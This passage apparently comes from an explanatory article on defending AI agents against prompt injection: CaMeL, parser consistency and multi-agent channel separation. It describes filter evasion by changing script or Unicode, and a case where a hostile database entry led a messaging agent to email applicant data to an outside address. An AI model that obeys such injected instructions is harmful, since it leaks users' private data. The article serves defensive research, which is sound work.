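A well-trained model with a classifier may be enough for an agent that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data. An agent that can pay bills needs a limit in code on whom it can pay, even if it sometimes has to stop and ask. The methods also work together. A trained model is less likely to write a misleading summary, which CaMeL can't prevent, and the code stops it from sending that summary to the wrong person.

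### Give all components one reading of the input

On the web, HTTP/2 and proxies that standardise requests guard against request smuggling by leaving servers only one way to read a message.

An LLM application can apply this principle to anything with a formal grammar, including web addresses, Markdown, database queries and file paths. The component that checks the data should use the same parser as the component that acts on it, or pass on the parsed result instead of the original text. The position of the check also matters. In Singh and Srinivasa's coding agent, a guard that examines tool calls can check only the path the model wrote, while the sandbox can check the file it leads to. If the path is an alias for a protected file, only the sandbox has the information needed to block access.

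No grammar determines what a sentence in ordinary language will make a model do. Natanzi and Tang note that attackers can get a message past a filter by changing its language, script or Unicode characters while preserving its meaning. Converting unusual characters to a standard form helps with some disguises, but it can't ensure that a filter and a model interpret every paraphrase the same way. Using the same model for both jobs wouldn't ensure this either, because a model's response also depends on the rest of its prompt. The attacker's text could also mislead the model in both roles.

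Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even agents protected by CaMeL can disagree about whether a piece of text is an instruction or data. They connected three such agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A hostile entry in the database contained an instruction to send the information to an outside email address as well.

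The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted. It then inserted the summary into the sentence that told the messaging agent what to do. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the hostile instruction and added an email to its program. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted label did not pass from the first agent to the second. The test ran with CaMeL's security policies turned off, and a policy on outside recipients might have blocked the email.

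Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, much as a prepared statement sends a command and its values separately. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent individually, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.
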